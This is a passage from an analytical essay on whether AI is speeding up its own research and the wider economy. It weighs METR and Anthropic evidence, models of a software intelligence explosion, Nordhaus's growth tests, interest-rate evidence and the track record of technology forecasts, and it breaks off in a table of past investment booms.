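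The last row matters because a programmer who works four times as fast does not get four times as many chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff provide a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their output raises the total only about 1.6-fold. The loop then has a fifth of the strength it needs. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, also from September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

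The fourfold gain is doubtful. Staff reported it for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and people are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

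Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

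Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much good code would produce less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that an eightfold increase in code more than doubles each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research tasks. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The improvement between the two models is large, but the task has a clear score and quick feedback, and current AI does best on tasks of that kind.

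Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. The best Claude model won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the 64 per cent, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

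The company has also given Claude a whole project, on the AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

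In September Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who calculated that if the trend continued, Claude would be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027.

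These figures measure how much of the work AI does, or how well it does it, but not whether progress is speeding up. If AI did 80 per cent of the work on a new model instantly, and people took as long as ever over the other 20 per cent, research would go five times as fast. It would stay at that speed, however much the AI improved, until the AI took over some of the remaining work. If new ideas were also getting harder to find, progress would start to slow again while the automated share stayed at 80 per cent. Progress could slow even at a company that had automated all of its research, if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find.

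Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, makes a related objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*. He thinks that human-level intelligence will take new ideas, and that Anthropic showed only that people can write code faster with AI. Anthropic replies that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reply if the question is whether AI can speed up ordinary progress, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary progress can continue indefinitely without the rarer ideas.

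### Has progress sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best public record of the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Its later figures, which run to September 2026, show that the pace then held steady, at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

That pattern looks more like Moore's law than like compounding, which would make each year's gain larger than the last. It resembles Moore's law because AI companies were adding researchers and computing power very quickly throughout. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests another cause for the recent fast growth in a different measure, the length of task that AI can complete. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicts that growth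 will slow once this spending takes up a sizeable part of their computing budgets, because they can then no longer increase it so fast.

In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI progress inside Anthropic had sped up. Its researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 as 1.7.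 METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If those rates held at Anthropic, and compute and efficiency raise scores in the same way, efficiency must have started improving about three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to nearly double.

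METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but think other causes played a large part in late 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The tasks behind the index are easy to check, so the scores may overstate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, and says most of the benefit still comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

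Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the report, took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

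The result also surprised people who had expected AI to help. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. That makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased the result.

Progress at twice the old speed still does not meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing. A one-off gain could also double the speed. If AI assistance doubled every researcher's output in a single year and then stopped improving, progress would jump before drifting back towards its old rate. In October 2026 this would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. The difference would show later, when the speed either kept rising or levelled off.

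*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes the first of these. In it, AI makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 and fifty times as fast by that September. thezvi thinks METR's finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam has the opposite impression, and argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* would predict.

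These findings can both be right, because METR measured how fast one company's models improved on well-defined tasks, while Naam looked at how long other companies' models could work on messy ones. But METR's report weakens the argument Naam made in September. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's argument included the claim that there was no sign yet of faster progress. There is now at least one sign, though it comes from a single company and most of the evidence is hidden.

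### If AI did all the research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the most detailed case that AI progress will accelerate. They imagine that AI can do every task in AI research, and that the supply of computer hardware then stops growing. Better software would let the same computers run more AI systems doing research, and these systems would improve the software further.

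They illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same computer can then run two such AIs. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling needs.

| | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs three times as many papers | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
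| Each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the first case, progress slows. In the second, the doublings come faster and faster. The arithmetic gives infinite progress after eight months, though physical limits would stop it before then. If each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the last, the pace stays constant.

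Eth and Davidson test whether progress is compounding by estimating how many times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The number has to be above one for progress to compound. In image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data. Allowing for improvements that these studies missed, Eth and Davidson guess 1 to 4 for AI software today. They lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power every year.

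This number is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, which they set at 1. So on their figures, AI that did all the work would put the loop almost exactly on the boundary. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the September estimate of a loop below the threshold describes researchers with AI assistants, whereas Eth and Davidson describe what happens after AI has replaced the researchers.

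Software could still improve quickly if the value fell short of the threshold. With a value of 0.7 and a first doubling that took one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find, citing the work on Moore's law as evidence. Noahpinion summarises a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

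This is a strong reason to expect progress to slow when research effort stays constant, but weaker evidence about a loop in which better AI supplies more research effort. According to figures from Bloom and his co-authors, effort on chips doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, far above Eth and Davidson's threshold of one. Chip progress did not accelerate because a chip with twice as many components did not do the work of twice as many engineers. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest if AI also fails to replace researchers, or if returns in AI software are much lower than in chips.

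Limited computing power is a more immediate obstacle. Researchers test ideas by training models, and about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips may spend most of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

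That reply holds only if researchers can learn from small experiments what works at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would bring no further benefit until companies had more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they expected more computing power each year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

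There is some evidence that AI agents doing research also run out of ideas quickly. In an experiment by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept making progress, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple-pickers who can reach only the lower branches. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, is more hopeful. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous mathematical problems in about three years, and he thinks AI research resembles mathematics in rewarding persistence. But testing an idea in AI research often requires training a new model, which checking a proof does not.

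Training also takes time. The first stage can occupy a large data centre for months, and each generation of AI would have to finish training before it could help build the next. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They think training time would delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

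Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold AI back even if it automates AI research. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a similar but stronger argument that nobody can get good at solving problems without access to them, and that AI can get this access only through slow and expensive use in the real world.

Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities alone are more likely to accelerate in the near term than both together, although an AI that excelled at research might discover methods that let later models learn from much less data. METR's finding is consistent with a narrow acceleration, because the index it used contains only easily checked tasks. If progress has doubled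 only on such tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's figure and still expect ordinary economic effects.

### Separating AI's contribution from everything else

Outside inputs have been growing so fast that nobody has yet seen AI progress without them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has risen a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That was possible partly because chipmakers could switch factories from other products to AI chips, which they can do only once. Local opposition is also growing. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

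If the growth of computing power slows, the slowdown will provide a natural test. Without a strong feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, AI progress should slow too. If progress instead kept its pace or sped up, that would be the best evidence so far that AI was sustaining the acceleration itself. The test could mislead if companies compensated by hiring many more researchers, so they would also have to publish staff numbers.

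A company could get an answer sooner by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, then comparing what the teams achieved with the same staff and computing power. Dividing the difference by the gap in the models' scores would give the figure that Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate from surveys. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI assistance. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has released figures on how its pretraining has improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same. If they did, the figures could show whether the pace is rising at more than one company, but not how much of the rise comes from AI.

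## Testing for faster growth across the whole economy

Faster progress inside AI companies would change little for most people if the world economy kept growing at 3 per cent a year. People who expect the whole economy to speed up usually compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions rather than with electricity. Farming and then industry raised the growth rate, whereas US growth per person stayed at about 2 per cent a year after the arrival of electricity and computers.

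### Why growth sped up in the past

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), divided two million years of history into three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry). World output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming, then grew more than a hundred times faster under industry. In his account, each new mode starts out tiny, grows faster than the old one, and eventually makes up most of the economy. He thought the pattern weakly suggested that another mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. But the pattern rests on only two transitions, and nothing in it suggests that AI in particular would start a third.

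In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer proposed a cause of accelerating growth. More people have more ideas, and for most of history better technology led to a larger population rather than higher incomes. The population's growth rate should therefore rise in proportion to its size. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the population would become infinite after 2,000 years. In reality, this feedback ended when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

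Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest, the Old World, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports his mechanism without relying on ancient growth rates, although the Old World also had better animals and crops to domesticate.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman modeled a more general feedback loop, in which people invest part of what they produce in more workers, machines and technology, which then produce more. When he fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, its median projection reached infinite output in 2047. Roodman did not take the date literally, and concluded that the model must leave out something, such as limited natural resources. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than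 the model implied.

### Garfinkel's objection and Davidson's argument

Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too weak to show steady acceleration. Most population figures before about 1500 are little better than guesses. The last few centuries can also account for much of the upward bend in a curve fitted to the whole record. Thousands of years of slow, uneven growth followed by one sharp rise around the industrial revolution would fit the data about as well as steady acceleration.

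Estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put the world's population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BCE and 5 to 20 million in 5000 BCE, so it may have grown twentyfold or shrunk by half between those dates. No statistical method can recover a trend in growth rates from figures this uncertain, so Garfinkel's objection seems right about Roodman's curve. It is weaker against Kremer's mechanism, which has some support from the separated regions.

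Davidson, who set the threshold of 30 per cent a year for explosive growth, took his main argument from economic models. He used the historical record as a reason not to rule out another acceleration, and did not need it to predict a date. Kremer's loop broke because higher output stopped producing more people. If AI could do human work, companies could use higher output to build more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and more output. A single jump around 1800 would not refute Davidson, because even one jump would show that growth can change a lot, though we could not tell from it when the next might come. His argument depends much more on whether AI can replace people in nearly all work, including physical work.

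### Why substitution matters so much

The Yale economist William Nordhaus made that condition measurable in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). By "singularity" he meant economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. His model has two inputs, information capital (such as computers and software) and everything else, which he treats as labour. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how far producers switch to information capital when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, they buy so much more of it that its share of their spending grows even as its price falls.

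The standard formula shows the consequences. For output *Y*, information *I*, human work *H* and elasticity σ, with equal weights on the two inputs:

Y = (½I^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose that human work stays fixed while information becomes vastly more plentiful.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after information grows 100-fold | Output after information grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
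| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never more than double, however good computers become, because labour limits production. An elasticity of 2 removes that limit, and growth can become self-reinforcing as the economy uses its extra output to make more information capital. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, Nordhaus found that growth became extremely rapid after about seventy years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

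He uses the example of aircraft to explain why this differs from earlier automation. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. As long as AI is only a tool, scarce human thinking limits output. Once human thinking is no longer essential, growth will probably accelerate, and physical capital, such as factories and power stations, becomes the bottleneck.

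### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether the US economy showed the signs that his model predicts before an acceleration. The results here come from his January 2017 revision, which uses data ending between 2012 and 2015. He published the paper in a journal in 2021.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Earlier estimates mostly between 0.7 and 1.25 | Ambiguous |
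| Productivity growth rises | Growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Its share rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | It shrank relative to output by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 4.6% in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, but information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Positive |
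| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Negative |

The most important test is also the least conclusive. Nordhaus estimated the elasticity of substitution for 1948–2014 at 1.08 if technology had favoured capital and labour equally, but at 0.66 if he allowed it to favour one of them increasingly over time. Because one estimate is above one and the other below, they imply opposite predictions about whether growth will accelerate. For information equipment alone, he estimated 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 after 2000.

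The last test in the table addresses the complaint that statisticians miss much of the improvement in digital technology. If they underestimated how much better an airline's software had become, the airline would seem to be producing more from the same inputs, and its measured total factor productivity would jump. Nordhaus looked for such jumps in dozens of industries. Productivity growth stood out in computer manufacturing, at 8 per cent a year, but even there it had slowed.

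According to Futurism, Nordhaus listed seven signs in one version of the paper, including an ever faster fall in the price of capital goods, and found only two of them. Capital goods outside computing were getting cheaper rather slowly. The cost of a computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not speed up. Cheaper computing accelerates growth only if it leads people to spend a larger share of their money on computing, and after 2000 computers became a smaller part of the capital stock even as their price fell.

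Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards fast-improving products. They were moving it slightly away from those products, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 per cent a year.

The result of the productivity test is still negative with newer official figures, which show that output per hour has grown more slowly since late 2019 than it did in the computer boom.

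Capital's share of income has kept rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share in American business outside farming at about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Nordhaus defines capital's share broadly, as all income other than pay, which puts it at about 46 per cent. In his simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year when capital's share reached 80 per cent. At the pace he measured, the share would reach 80 per cent in the late 2090s, almost exactly when he predicted. The share began rising long before generative AI, so AI can't have caused most of the increase.

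The other results in the table are unchanged here and predate the current spending on data centres. That spending could push the two capital-stock tests towards a positive result even if AI replaced no workers, because these tests count the machines companies have bought rather than what the machines can do.

### What interest rates imply about growth

Nordhaus's tests use figures about the past. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed one based on what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more, so long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Investors who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save, so that belief should raise rates too. High rates therefore can't be used to tell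 whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, but low rates should count as evidence against both.

The simplest version of the theory is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent a year and γ equal to 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent.

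The same theory shows how strongly investors would need to believe in explosive growth before their belief was visible in the bond market. Suppose growth stays at 2 per cent for twenty years and then either stays there or jumps to 30 per cent.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 20 | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

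A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth barely raises interest rates. Bonds are valuable mainly because they pay out if the boom never comes, when their owners will need the money, and that outcome is still 90 per cent likely. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but not that they consider it impossible.

Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results using forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. They acknowledge that the bond comparison shows only a correlation and that its data points overlap. The comparison also covers ordinary variation in growth, so applying the theory to growth of 30 per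 cent goes far beyond the data.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or the market was badly wrong. The yield on thirty-year US inflation-protected bonds has since risen, from about 1.5 per cent then to about 2.5 per cent at the end of 2025. If AI were the only cause, a rise of one percentage point would imply about a 27 per cent chance of explosive growth under the simple model. But heavy government borrowing could also explain the rise, and similar bonds yielded about 4 per cent in early 2000. The guide to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, still treats it as something to explain that interest rates don't reflect the growth Silicon Valley expects.

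### Bond yields and new AI models

If AI were pushing interest rates up, good news about AI should raise them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead found that long-term US government bond yields fell around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was clear only around the 17 releases that were followed by an earlier median forecast for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus.

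Other news also moves bonds, so they compared these changes with changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the fall in yields over 15 trading days either side of a release was unlikely to be chance, but the result over 30 days was not statistically significant. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) weakens the finding further, because it reports that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to tell from zero.

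Under the simplest theory, each release in the 30-date sample lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic while investing heavily in AI companies. The theory also allows another explanation, that each release made extinction or unlimited abundance less likely, but this isn't much easier to believe. The theory probably leaves out something important, and economists have suggested several possibilities.

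The people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that rates would rise substantially, because households would compete to own wealth before AI arrived. Two reasonable models by the same economist thus give opposite predictions for interest rates. Nordhaus also expected real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated, although his model's equations seem to imply a rising return on capital.

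Rates could also fall because wealthy shareholders save most of their gains, or because faster growth would make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt the second explanation, since the cost of insuring against a US default did not follow the same pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that part of economic growth is new products, and someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2045 may save more now to afford it.

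Share prices are hard to use as a test instead. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and fear of extinction would lower share prices. Interest rates are still worth watching, but a flat or falling rate is much weaker evidence against an approaching boom than it seemed in 2023.

### How much warning the tests give

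A common complaint about tests of this kind is that they confirm an acceleration only once it has begun, which is plainly true of the growth rate. In slides from 2026, Korinek lists the symptoms of a take-off in chronological order, with rapid economic growth last, after rapid progress in other sciences, a fall in the value of mental work, and robots that can build more robots. Someone who waited for the GDP figures would miss the earlier symptoms.

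Nordhaus thought that capital's share of income would give people time to prepare. The amount of time depends on the elasticity. In his model, if the elasticity is 1.25, capital's share rises from 46 to 80 per cent only after the effective amount of capital per worker has grown about 2,300-fold. If the elasticity is 2, a 22-fold increase is enough. His projection of about a century extends the past trend in a straight line, so it assumes that AI won't make it easier to replace people than it was in 2015. AI companies are trying to make it easier, so the projection is a poor guide to when an acceleration might start.

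The same tests can also give a false positive. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI's share of income rises at first even when AI remains only a tool, then falls as human work becomes the bottleneck. A few years of rising income for the owners of AI would therefore be as consistent with that outcome as with an approaching boom.

The tests are better at ruling out claims about the present and forecasts with an early date. Labour still receives more than half of American business income, so machines have not yet made workers superfluous to the economy. Nordhaus's simulation implies that for growth to reach 20 per cent a year by 2035, capital's share of income must rise by nearly 4 percentage points a year from now on, about eight times as fast as it rose after 2000. If the share rises by only half a point a year, anyone who still forecasts such growth by 2035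 would have to explain how output could grow so fast while workers still received so much of the income.

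## Measuring hype: missed promises and investment booms

A forecast of 20 per cent growth by 2035 has a number and a date, so people can later check whether it was right. Much of what critics call hype is vaguer, but two parts of it leave records. Companies and commentators promise that a technology will do something by a certain year, and investors pay for equipment that only future income can repay.

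### How old forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists graded the list. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. More recently, the programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists, most of them from a list on Wikipedia, and Karnofsky discussed the forecasting records of three science-fiction writers on his blog, Cold Takes.

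| Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | Under 50% (about 80% in computing and communications) |
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Under 50% |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% |
| Isaac Asimov, novelist | About 50% |
| Robert Heinlein, novelist | About 35% |

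These rates are hard to compare, because some predictions are much easier to get right than others. Luu gives 100 per cent to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims. Graders also differ in strictness. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86 per cent, while Luu counted 7 per cent from the same list. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year annually. The worldwide figure was about 0.3 years, and the rise did not speed up.

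Luu thinks the forecasters who did best knew their field in depth. But he picked his successful examples from memory, which favours people he remembered for being right. Cold Takes judges futurists in general less harshly and calls the novelists' record "fine", because they made detailed predictions thirty or more years ahead. There is no agreed standard for a good score.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did best at predicting when something would happen, and experts did best at predicting whether it would happen. Events were as likely to arrive sooner than forecast as later, which counts against the common belief that technology forecasts always predict events too early. Famous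 futurists may be too optimistic simply because they became famous for bold predictions.

A vague forecast can't be counted as a failure because no one can score it. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, studied old forecasts for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy (2026), she warned against any that lacked a date, a measure and a testable event.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, which agrees with Albright's figure of 80 per cent. Wise, however, found that people predicted new technologies significantly better than they predicted their effects. The record therefore gives some support to forecasts that AI systems will keep improving, but less to forecasts of how they will affect jobs or growth.

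### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

The research company Gartner publishes a yearly chart that places new technologies along a single curve. Expectations rise sharply, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary use. If technologies really followed this path, disappointment with AI would be a sign that it would later succeed.

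Few technologies follow the full Gartner hype cycle. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the charts from 2000 to 2016 and could trace only a handful of technologies through roughly the whole cycle. More than fifty appeared on the charts for only one year. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, while many others spread without a slump. It also estimated that six in ten of those that slump never recover. If AI slumped, that estimate alone would suggest that it was more likely than not to stay there.

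Even these counts may overstate how well the model fits, because Gartner's own analysts decide where to place each technology on the curve, and they draw the same curve every year whether or not the technologies have followed it.

### Misses on AI in both directions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments) to predict how AI would perform on benchmarks. The typical superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its newer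 panel of experts was still substantially underestimating progress.

The same forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to get cheaper, but its cost rose. So their error on AI probably did not come only from a general caution about technology.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In early 2026 it graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario came out in April 2025, so at that pace the events it predicted for September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which may have narrowed the gap, though only at that company.

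Company leaders have also predicted progress sooner than it came. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, by Anthropic's count, Claude was writing a little over 80 per cent of the company's code, and most other companies presumably used AI less. AI's share of coding had grown as he predicted, but more slowly, and anyone who had dismissed the claim outright would have been further off. In another 2025 forecast, cited by The Indian Express, he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, which nobody can judge until 2030.

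AI has thus progressed faster than most forecasters expected but more slowly than the boldest ones promised. Anyone who calls AI overhyped because of missed promises needs to specify whose promises they mean.

### Three investment booms

The record of the gap between investment and income is fuller for three earlier booms. The investment figures for the American booms come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study by a finance professor at Columbia Business School.

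| Boom | Investment | What investors lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of GDP in the peak year, 1847 | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds, 1845–50 | About 6,000 miles of line |
| US electricity, 1920s | About 1.1% of GDP a year, 1905–25 | An index of utility shares fell by 88%, 1929–34 | Power stations, grids and electrified factories |
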